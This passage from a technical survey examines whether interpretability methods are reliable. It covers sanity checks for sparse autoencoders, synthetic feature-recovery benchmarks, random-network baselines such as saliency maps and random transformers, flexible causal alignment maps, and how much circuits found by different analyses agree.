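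These measures rank SAEs differently. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, reconstruct slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK SAEs but do better on probing and editing. When the true features are unknown, it is hard to know which measure to trust.

### Recovering features from synthetic data

One way to test SAEs against known features is to train them on synthetic activations generated from features chosen in advance, instead of on a language model's activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space to serve as features, and generated each activation by summing about 20 of them with random strengths. They trained four kinds of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's direction was above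 0.8.

When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three architectures explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features (BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200). Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's strict limit on each input allows fewer alternative solutions than a limit on the average across inputs.

In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four architectures explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones. The SAEs missed less of the feature activity than these low percentages suggest, because the most common 8% of features account for a little over half of all activity under the distribution that Korznikov and colleagues used. The rarest features appear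 about once in 300,000 samples, so an SAE can explain most of the variance while missing nearly all of the rare features.

### Partly random SAEs on a real model

For real activations, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stays random. If a metric detects learned features, the ordinary SAE should clearly win. They built three baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, every latent has a random direction that never changes. Training adjusts only the encoder and the constants, so it can learn when to use each direction but not where the direction points.
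- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions also start out random, but training may move them. After each step, the algorithm pulls back any direction whose cosine similarity with its starting value has dropped below 0.8.
- In the frozen encoder, the random part is what makes a latent respond. Training can change the threshold at which it becomes active and the direction it contributes, but not the pattern it responds to.

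The idea for the soft-frozen version came from observing how an ordinary SAE trains. After 5% of the training steps, most of the SAE's directions had barely moved, but it already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end of training.

The main tests used layer 12 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, where each activation has 2,304 dimensions. The SAEs had 73,728 latents, about 160 of them active at a time. The headline result is that the baselines nearly match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing with one latent and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But these figures don't all come from the same baseline, as the results for BatchTopK show:

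| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The soft-frozen decoder does as well as the trained SAE on editing and nearly as well on interpretability, but is further behind on probing. The frozen decoder comes close to the trained SAE on probing but does badly on editing. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7, on a test where random guessing scores 0.5. Across all settings, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. It is therefore too strong to say that the baselines as a group match the trained SAE, though the gaps are surprisingly small.

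Some of the small gaps are also uninformative, because neither the trained SAEs nor the baselines did much better at editing than an edit that changes nothing, which scores about 0.5. On a later layer of Gemma-2 and on Llama-3-8B, the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, and the best baselines were within about 0.02 of them.

Latents in the soft-frozen decoder can still partly align with features during training. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost perpendicular, so a latent can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its random start and still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a learned feature ($0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$). Korznikov and colleagues correctly calculate that the latents have practically no chance of aligning fully with a given feature, but partial alignment may be enough to detect or edit it. When they raised the limit from 0.8 to 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity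 to about 0.3, the editing score fell from 0.73 to 0.68 and the probing score from 0.66 to 0.64, so partial alignment probably doesn't fully explain the baseline's scores.

In both decoder baselines, moreover, the encoder is free to learn. This matters because probing and interpretability scores depend only on when latents are active. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, demonstrated this on a publicly released SAE for Gemma-2 by shuffling the decoder, so that each latent was active at the usual times but contributed another latent's direction. Chanin also tested a fully random SAE, with thresholds set to keep the usual number of latents active:

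| | Trained | Shuffled decoder | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Interpretability | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The fully random SAE is clearly worse on all three measures, so the metrics can separate a trained SAE from a random one. Its interpretability score of 0.69 is even slightly below what a judge would get by always answering "no" on SAEBench's standard mix of passages. The metrics distinguish poorly between a fully trained SAE and one trained with some of its parts held fixed.

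### Testing the metrics on known features

Chanin's main test of the metrics used SynthSAEBench (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a much larger set of synthetic features designed to resemble a language model's more closely. It has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions, and about 34 features are active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, and many are correlated. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, in which a specific feature (say, "golden retriever") can be active only when its parent ("dog") is, and two children of the same parent are never active together.

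The recommended SAE has 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso believe that SAEs for language models are always too narrow as well. Two scores measure recovery. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each latent with a different feature so that their directions match as well as possible, then averages the cosine similarities. The F1 score treats each latent as a detector for its closest feature and combines precision and recall, so it depends on whether the two are active at the same times.

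In the original study, no SAE recovered the features perfectly. A Matryoshka SAE had the best F1, about 0.88, while classifiers trained with the correct labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the highest explained variance but low MCC and F1, apparently because they could use chance overlaps between directions to improve the reconstruction. Explained variance is therefore a poor way to choose between architectures, even when the features exactly match the assumptions behind SAEs.

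It is less clear which architecture recovers the most. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAEs on SynthSAEBench and found that TopK did best and Matryoshka worst. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't include TopK, but they ranked Matryoshka above BatchTopK and JumpReLU, the reverse of Korznikov and colleagues' result. The two studies used different training settings and somewhat different recovery scores, and it isn't clear which difference explains the reversal.

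For the later study of the metrics, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data, using five architectures at seven levels of sparsity. The study also included four controls. Three were degraded copies of one trained SAE: one with random weights, one with random weights but the original sparsity, and one with a shuffled decoder. The fourth, a "perfect oracle", had the true directions of the 4,096 most common features and their exact activations.

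Chanin then created synthetic versions of three SAEBench metrics. For sparse probing, the concepts were single features or combinations such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098". The other two metrics test whether ablating a few latents removes one concept and nothing else:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as one that has learned to use gender to predict profession. The evaluators ablate the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears.
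- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses several related classes, such as four professions. The evaluators ablate the latents that matter most for one class and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

A good metric should rank the 35 trained SAEs in roughly the same order as a ranking by how well they recover the true features. The table gives each metric's rank correlation with MCC. "Covered" features are the 4,096 most common ones, which Chanin assumes the SAEs have mostly learned.

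| Metric and number of latents used or ablated | Fewest | Middle | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, single covered features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing, combinations of covered features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |
| TPP, covered features (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| TPP, other features (10, 100, 500) | 0.42 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

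Sparse probing does best, although it mainly tracks how well the directions match. With 16 latents and single features, its correlation with F1 is −0.22. Chanin attributes this to the classifier's adjustable threshold, which means that a latent that is active too often does not lower the score. Probing is also poor at distinguishing between good SAEs. With 16 latents, nearly all the trained SAEs scored above 0.99 on single features, while their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

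At SCR's standard setting of 10 latents, the oracle ranks below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR looks acceptable when the oracle is left out. With 500 latents, better SAEs tend to get worse SCR scores. TPP at its standard setting is unrelated to MCC, and its correlation with F1 is −0.69. Its correlation with MCC is higher for features that the SAEs supposedly haven't learned than for those they have. SCR and TPP also did worse than the other metrics on real activations. With 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs for Gemma-2 trained for longer. Chanin recommends against using either metric, even though the shuffled SAE and the random SAE correctly scored near zero on both for the real model.

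This test omits automated interpretability and causal editing because synthetic features come with no text for a judge to read or language model to edit. The soft-frozen decoder came closest to a trained SAE on these two metrics.

The metrics are also noisy. Chanin ran each one five times on the same SAE, changing only the random seed. For probing with one latent, a difference between single runs of two SAEs means little unless it is at least about 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder is only 0.03, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise. A newer version of the probing test, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and can detect meaningful differences of 0.004. It is the most reliable metric Chanin examined, and running the three partly random baselines on it would show how much of the apparent tie is noise.

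### Do trained SAEs find real features?

If a trained SAE and a partly random one get the same score on a metric, that score can't establish that the trained SAE has found the model's features. The trained SAE may still have learned them without the metric detecting it. In the first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". In the revised version, they more cautiously present the results as a critique of the evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

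Korznikov and colleagues still draw the stronger conclusion in one place. They repeated the comparison with TopK, the architecture that had recovered 99.9% of the equally common synthetic features, and again found the baselines competitive. They infer that TopK's success on synthetic data doesn't carry over to real activations. That may be true, but if the metrics can't detect whether an SAE has learned features, a tie on those metrics is no evidence that TopK has failed to learn them.

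Results are similar when researchers randomize the language model instead of the SAE. According to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, SAEs often get comparable interpretability scores on trained transformers and on ones with random weights.

Another approach is to test whether SAEs are useful, which doesn't require knowing the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* does this by testing SAEs as a basis for classifiers in difficult conditions, such as scarce data or noisy labels. According to Chanin's summary, they did worse than plain logistic regression on the activations. However, *Steering LLMs?* (2026) argues that SAEs can outperform simple baselines at steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. It treats SAE latents as linear probes whose labels nobody knows yet. This is a weaker claim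 than saying the latents are the units the model computes with, and the random baselines do less to undermine it.

Defenders of SAEs can also object, as with MIB, that tests based on concepts chosen in advance give SAEs no credit for finding anything else. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that TopK SAEs reconstruct sentence representations well but, as one would expect, match a predefined set of concepts less closely than SAEs trained to match it. The objection is a fair defence of SAEs as a tool for exploration, but it doesn't help establish that a particular latent is real.

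Another possibility is that SAEs learn features as groups of latents. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that latents that change between training runs still span similar subspaces together. Korznikov and colleagues reply that people usually label and edit latents one at a time. When they also probed with five latents, the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.85 and the best baseline scored 0.80. They consider this advantage marginal, but it is larger than the gap with one latent.

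A different objection to the synthetic tests is that they assume the structure SAEs look for. In both datasets, every activation is a sparse sum of fixed directions. Real models may represent some concepts in other ways, for instance as curved surfaces. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "lower-bound test" because an SAE that fails even when its central assumption is true by construction is unlikely to work on a real model.

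Gupta and colleagues made the same argument for InterpBench, and it has the same weakness here, because synthetic data may be harder than a real model in some respects. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has, how much they overlap or how strongly they are correlated, so they had to choose these settings. Their SAEs also have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, which makes some mixing of features hard to avoid. But this objection doesn't apply to Korznikov and colleagues' simplest test, in which the SAEs had the right sparsity and exactly as many latents as features, and three of the four architectures recovered almost nothing.

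Whether a metric appears reliable also depends on the choice of settings. Chanin repeated the test on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and the correlation between standard SCR and MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, although each variant had only five trained SAEs. Sparse probing of single covered features had correlations of 0.90 and 1.00 on two variants but zero on the third, where features were active half as often. Chanin attributes the zero to an irregular relationship between sparsity and recovery on that variant, not to a failure of the metric. Nobody knows which variant is closest to a real language model, so even the best-supported metric may not be reliable on real models.

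## Explanations found in untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no mechanisms, so researchers can use it as a control. If a method seems to find a learned mechanism in a random network, the finding is a false positive, and a similar finding in a trained network needs better evidence.

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis of the scans reported spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the photographs.

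The analysis had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 10,000 tests on pure noise produce about 500 false positives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the mistake on BERT, an early language model, with fully random weights. It tests whether the principal components of each layer's activations correlate with the sentiment of 300 sentences from film reviews, and some of the correlations pass the threshold. A standard correction would probably remove these results, but it wouldn't help where a random network scores far above chance, as happens with several interpretability methods.

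### Saliency maps

An early use of this control in AI was on saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the pixels that mattered to an image classifier's decision. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether these maps depend on what the classifier has learned.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports two tests. In the first, the researchers replaced trained weights with random ones, working back from the output towards the input and recomputing the saliency maps as they went. This took 17 steps in the largest network, Inception v3, a classifier trained on ImageNet photographs. In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained small networks until the networks got more than 95% of these arbitrary labels right. Such a network has only memorised its training set, and its accuracy on new images is no better than guessing,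 so a map that explains how images relate to labels should differ from the one for a network trained on the true labels.

The plain gradient, which measures how much a small change in each pixel would change the output, passed both tests. GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, also passed both. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back to the image, failed because it gave almost the same map no matter how many layers were random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by GradCAM's, also failed.

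Integrated gradients and a simpler method, gradient times input, had mixed results. After several steps of randomisation, their maps still showed a bird and ranked pixels by absolute importance in a similar order. But when Adebayo and colleagues also considered whether each pixel counted for or against the class, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost immediately. The bird remains visible because these methods multiply the gradient by the image. In a picture of a handwritten digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so even a random gradient produces a map in the shape of the digit.

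Guided backpropagation's maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no trained model. Adebayo and colleagues showed how this can happen in a network with a single random 3×3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. This pattern of activity is constant across a uniform area and changes at an edge, so edges stand out whatever the filter's weights are. A person who sees a bird's outline in such a map can easily mistake it for evidence that the classifier has recognised a bird.

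### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers can compare saliency maps for the same image before and after randomising the network. They can't do the same with SAE latents, because they train a new SAE for each network and its latents would differ even without randomisation. They have to compare the SAEs' scores instead, which tests the metric more directly than the method.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE and left the language model alone. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues did the reverse. They trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models, a family of open language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters. For each size, they compared the trained model with four others:

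- a model whose weights were all random, but with the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix
- the same, except that it kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output)
- the model as it was before training started
- a noise control, which kept the trained weights but received a new random vector for every token, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

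They sampled 100 latents from each SAE. To score interpretability, they had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each latent and then judge whether the tokens marked in a passage activated it.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. This overlap isn't universal. In the smallest models, the random networks scored worse relative to the trained one, and earlier researchers found clear differences between trained and random networks in a one-layer transformer and in transformers trained on chess games.

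Many latents in the random networks respond to a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", which makes them easy to describe and helps explain the high scores. Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy, which is low when a latent's activity is concentrated on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many. Entropy stays low in random models but rises in the later layers of trained models, and some latents in trained models respond to many different tokens but still fit their descriptions. The average interpretability score doesn't reflect this difference because recognising one word earns full credit.

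A random network can keep words distinct because each token starts with the same vector every time. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of feature directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed, but the sparse list $z$ is the same, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix, but in toy experiments random MLPs also preserved this kind of structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. The noise control also supports this explanation, because the scores fell to about chance when words had no consistent vectors, even though the weights were trained.

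Heap and colleagues' results show that a high average score is not evidence of learned computation. They don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and their entropy results suggest that SAEs do find some learned computation.

### Matching an algorithm to almost any network

Causal methods test what happens when someone changes a network's activations. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) showed that these methods can also find an algorithm in a random network if they are flexible enough.

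The flexibility comes from the alignment map, an invertible function $\phi$ that rewrites a layer's activations in new coordinates. Some of these coordinates are supposed to hold a variable of the algorithm. To test this, researchers replace those coordinates with their values from a source input, then use $\phi^{-1}$ to convert the result back into ordinary activations. In distributed alignment search (DAS), $\phi$ is essentially a rotation. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the method, allows any invertible function.

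Sutter and colleagues proved that with no limit on $\phi$, there is always a map with a perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for any algorithm that solves the task. The proof has five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be counted, as strings of text can.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
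4. The network is large enough to give each step of the algorithm its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare per layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Since every input has its own activation, the map can give each input a unique code and write that code into every coordinate. Each coordinate then identifies the whole input, so any variable that depends on the input can be read from it. After a swap, the coordinates contain codes from two different inputs. This combination never occurs in normal operation, so $\phi^{-1}$ can be defined to map it to an activation that makes the network give the output the algorithm would give.

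In the addition example from MIB, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the zero carry from 30 + 47 should change the answer from 42 to 32. An unrestricted map can identify both sums from their codes, look up 32, and return an activation that produces it. Because the map does the arithmetic, the network only needs to be able to output "32".

The theorem does not cover random networks, because they don't solve the task. Sutter and colleagues tested those experimentally, using reversible neural networks as non-linear maps. In their first task, the input is two pairs of vectors, and the correct answer is "yes" if the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. On a small random network, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% for an algorithm that checks each pair and compares the results.

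They then tried IOI on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm had one variable, the order in which the names appear, and the network only had to rank the correct name above the other one. With a non-linear map, random models of every size reached 100% IIA. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training. The IIA of a linear map roughly followed the model's accuracy.

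The test sentences behind these scores were new, but they used the same names as the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-parameter model and remained perfect on the trained one. Presumably the map had memorised how to make the random network produce particular names, whereas in the trained network it could use a general mechanism for choosing between names. Testing on new names therefore restored much of the difference between the two networks.

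It may not be enough to tell two algorithms apart in a trained network, however. Sutter and colleagues also used networks with a planted mechanism. The task was to compute "(a and b) or (b and c)", where each letter stands for whether two vectors match. One algorithm first works out "a and b" and "b and c". The other works out "a or c" and then combines it with b, which always gives the same answer. They trained one network to use each algorithm and then tested both algorithms on both networks:

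| Planted algorithm | Linear map, planted algorithm | Linear map, other algorithm | Non-linear map, other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a and b", "b and c" first | about 100% | about 75% | almost 100% |
| "a or c" first | about 100% | about 65% | about 100% |

The linear map identified the planted algorithm, while the non-linear map fitted both algorithms. Training had put the variables into separate groups of neurons, which is the easiest case for a linear map, so this result doesn't show that linear maps would identify the right algorithm in a naturally trained model.

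The limit on the map determines how much of the computation the map can do itself. A rotation can select directions, but it can't look up answers for arbitrary pairs of inputs. It may also miss variables that the network stores non-linearly. For example, other researchers have found that language models represent the days of the week on a circle. Sutter and colleagues give no general rule for how complex a map should be, but recommend a linear one if there is reason to believe the relevant features are linear. Even linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they may also contribute to the answer.

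### Explanations as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a general remedy, which is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. On this view, an explanation is a simplified model of the network, fitted to a limited sample of its activations and outputs, and its purpose is to answer certain questions about the network. Its expected error is

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(q(\mathfrak{C}),\ S_e(q))\big]$$

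where $\mu$ is the distribution of questions, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer for the network on the inputs of interest, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ predicts, and $D$ measures the difference. Many existing scores fit this formula. For interchange interventions, each question is what the network will output after a particular swap, $D$ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and IIA is $1 - L$.

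Researchers would state which questions and which kinds of explanation they are considering, report how uncertain the estimate is, and test it against explicit alternatives. These could include a fully random network, a network in which only some layers are random, a partly trained network, and the same analysis with shuffled labels. Each tests something different. For example, keeping the trained embeddings and randomising everything after them tests whether the later layers add anything.

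The test itself is simple. Apply the same method to $B$ random versions of the network and count how many score at least as high as the real one. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{count}}{B + 1}$$

Suppose a probe predicts sentiment from a trained model's activations with 78% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. The same kind of probe is then trained on each of 100 untrained copies of the model with random weights. These probes average 72% accuracy, and 6 of them reach 78% or more. The p-value is 7/101, or about 0.07, so the result isn't significant at the 5% level. On average, probes on the untrained copies achieve 22 of the 28 points by which the original probe beats guessing. If none of them had reached 78%, the p-value would have been 1/101, or about 0.01, the lowest possible with 100 random networks. A p-value below 0.05 requires at least 20 random networks.

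*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three real examples, each using 100 random networks. When probes were used to predict the sentiment of film reviews, those on every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but none was significantly better than probes on random versions of the network. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on random versions. Training may still have helped with sentiment, since the advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers and a larger sample might have shown a significant difference.

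In the third example, linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of a 160-million-parameter Pythia model as it read their names. The trained embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45, meaning the probe accounted for 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers on top of those embeddings reduced this to about 0.38. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The size of the improvement is more informative here than its significance, because the standard deviation was measured across random networks, whose scores must have varied very little.

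The paper goes too far in claiming that comparison with fully random networks eliminates all dead-salmon results. A test at the 5% level can still let through one false result in twenty, and someone who tests every layer needs to correct for the number of layers. The original salmon result came from failing to correct for multiple tests.

### What a random network's score can refute

Unlike a dead salmon, a random network does carry information about its input. Its architecture can also be useful. Adebayo and colleagues cite work in which researchers fitted a randomly initialised image network to a single picture and used it to remove noise or fill in missing parts. An SAE that finds a latent for "trainers" in a random transformer may therefore have found something real, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. For the same reason, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the random network's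 score as a baseline and focuses on how much the trained network improves on it.

I think this is right for probes, as long as the claim changes accordingly. A random network's $R^2$ of 0.38 is a serious objection to citing the trained network's whole score as evidence that its layers have learned geography, though it is compatible with saying that coordinates can be decoded from the last layer.

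Subtracting the random network's score is less useful when that score is already perfect. With familiar names, the non-linear maps reached 100% on random models, so a trained model could not have done better. An algorithm in the random network can't explain the score either, because the network couldn't do the task. The test then has to change, as it did when Sutter and colleagues switched to new names. For guided backpropagation, subtraction would leave almost nothing, since the saliency map hardly depends on the weights.

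If an explanation scores better on a trained network than on a random one, training affected the score, but the explanation may still be wrong. The networks with planted algorithms were trained, and the non-linear map still fitted the wrong algorithm as well as the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats this as the deeper problem, because incompatible explanations, including different circuits in one trained network, can fit the same evidence equally well.

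## Agreement between circuits found by different analyses

When incompatible explanations fit a network equally well, researchers can check which one recurs across analyses. A circuit found by one method on one set of prompts may reflect those prompts, the random seed or a quirk of the method. If a second method with different weaknesses finds the same circuit on other prompts, the circuit is much less likely to be an artifact, because unrelated errors would rarely produce the same result.

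This argument assumes that the two analyses don't share a weakness and that the network has only one circuit to find, and either assumption can be false.

### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of parts two circuits share divided by the number of different parts they contain between them. If the circuits have $a$ and $b$ parts and share $s$ of them, this is

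$$J = \frac{s}{a + b - s}$$

The index is 0 for circuits with nothing in common and 1 for identical ones. For example, *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) compares the 15 components that EAP ranked highest on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15 heads from Wang and colleagues' circuit. The two lists contained 21 distinct components, 9 of which were in both, so the index was 9/21, or 0.43.

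Whether 0.43 is high depends on the size of the circuits. Two random sets of 200 connections out of GPT-2 small's 32,491 would have an index of about 0.003, while two random halves of the network would have about 0.33. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, ran the same extraction twice on one model and got an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80 between the ten highest-scoring groups of connections, only slightly above the 0.75 to 0.77 for random selections of matching size.

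Researchers used to judge new discovery methods by how much their circuits overlapped with circuits found by hand, and edge attribution patching (EAP) did well on this test. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) showed that EAP's circuits could still perform badly. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, they were completely unfaithful until they contained 1,000 connections. EAP did not give a high score to the connection from the input to the first MLP layer, which the task depends on, though other methods did. Leaving out one connection can stop a circuit from working while barely changing its overlap with another circuit, as measured by the Jaccard index.

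Hanna and colleagues also took the circuits for eight tasks and tested each one on the other tasks. Overlap predicted faithfulness overall, with a correlation of 0.87 for components and 0.86 for connections, but not when overlap was moderate. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a thing's category (diamonds are gems) had a component overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 for faithfulness on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit scored 0.2 on the category task. The Jaccard index is the same in both directions, so it can't capture this difference.

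### Methods with the same weakness

EAP, EAP-IG and the newer variant EAP-GP all use gradients. In Seth and colleagues' test, their overlaps with the published IOI heads were 0.43, 0.43 and 0.50. Contextual decomposition instead tracks how much of each activation comes from a chosen source. Its circuit contained none of those heads but was still faithful, scoring 0.89 and 1.00 on two versions of the test.

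Someone who ran only the three gradient methods would therefore see them agree and might take that as confirmation. The zero overlap exaggerates the disagreement, however, because 12 of the 15 components chosen by contextual decomposition are MLP layers and the reference list contains only attention heads. The comparison also used only one seed.

Repeating one method is an even weaker check. Seth and colleagues ran EAP-IG with three seeds on two tasks in each of six models, and the circuits for each task and model overlapped by 0.80 to 0.92 on average. This shows that the result doesn't depend much on the sample of prompts, but it doesn't rule out errors that EAP-IG makes every time.

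### When more than one circuit is right

The redundancy that Wang and colleagues' completeness test checks for can also make two sound analyses disagree. Suppose a network outputs A OR B, where A and B are components that each have a value of 0 or 1 and are equal on every test input. If ablating a component sets it to 0, a circuit that keeps only A outputs A OR 0, which equals A and so matches the network on every test input. A circuit that keeps only B does equally well. Both are perfectly faithful and neither could be smaller, but their Jaccard index is 0.

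When two components can each do the same job, a search like ACDC, which removes parts one at a time, will drop whichever it tests first. It must then keep the other, so the circuit it finds depends on the order of testing.

An input with A = 1 and B = 0 would show that the circuit {B} is incomplete, because {B} outputs 0 where the network outputs 1. The reverse input would show the same for {A}. The network's mechanism contains both components, so the disagreement between two searches is a useful clue to a backup that neither circuit reveals by itself.

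The same example helps explain an older difficulty, the disagreement problem in feature attribution. Attribution methods score how much each feature of the input mattered to a prediction, and different methods often give different scores for the same model. Sheng and Fu cite work on this from 2022 as a precedent for disagreements about circuits. If A and B are input features and both equal 1, three reasonable definitions of importance give three answers:

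| Definition of importance | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Drop in the output when only this feature is removed | 0 | 0 |
| Output when only this feature is present | 1 | 1 |
| Average increase when the features are added in either order (the Shapley value) | 1/2 | 1/2 |

None of these is a mistake. They answer different questions, and they conflict only if someone treats them all as measurements of one quantity.

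Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, showed that trained networks can have many valid explanations. They used networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different circuits reproduced this network's answers without error, and the neurons in each circuit they examined could be interpreted as logic gates in several consistent ways.

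Méloux and colleagues then started from an algorithm and looked for it in the network. XOR has more than one natural algorithm. For example, "a or b, but not both" gives the same answers as "a without b, or b without a". They tested only two candidate algorithms, and each had perfect interchange intervention accuracy at several places in the network.

The XOR result proves that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but it doesn't show how often multiple explanations meet those criteria in language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, which leaves few ways to rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can be tested on far more inputs, but it also has far more parts from which to build alternative explanations.

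### Two auditors and one model

Researchers cannot list every candidate circuit in a language model, but they can vary the analysis and see how the resulting circuit changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for IOI in GPT-2 small. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Providers might submit a circuit as documentation, but it would be of little use if a second competent auditor, using the same software with other reasonable settings, would submit an incompatible one.

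Mahale varied seven choices: the discovery objective, the type of ablation, the source of the replacement activations, the metric for judging a circuit, the threshold that sets its size, the wording of the prompts, and the seed that selects them. Of the 15,840 combinations that ran, 7,561 produced a circuit. All the discovery methods used gradients, so the study compares settings within one family of methods.

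The median pair of circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.04. To see whether this would matter to an auditor, Mahale used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about where most of it lies (early, middle or late layers) and how large it is. The flip rate is the probability that two randomly chosen combinations give different statements:

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

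where $N$ is the number of combinations and $n_c$ is the number that give statement $c$. If two analyses point to early layers and a third points to late ones, two of the three pairs differ and $F$ is 0.67.

The flip rate for the whole grid was 0.73. The most common statement, with 41% of the combinations, described a large circuit mainly in the early layers. The second most common, with 28%, described a small circuit mainly in the late layers. Fixing the metric lowered the flip rate to 0.59, while fixing the seed lowered it by less than 0.001. Checking a circuit with several seeds would therefore have revealed almost none of this variation.

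Much of the disagreement came from differences in circuit size. Discovered circuits of equal size had a flip rate of 0.2746, compared with 0.4230 for random circuits of the same sizes, so the discovered circuits carry some information about the model. But at 5,000 and 10,000 connections, every circuit gets the same statement, including the random ones. Leaving out those two sizes raises the flip rates to about 0.45 for discovered circuits and 0.70 for random ones. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits have the lower flip rate, because they are spread across the whole model and nearly always get the same statement.

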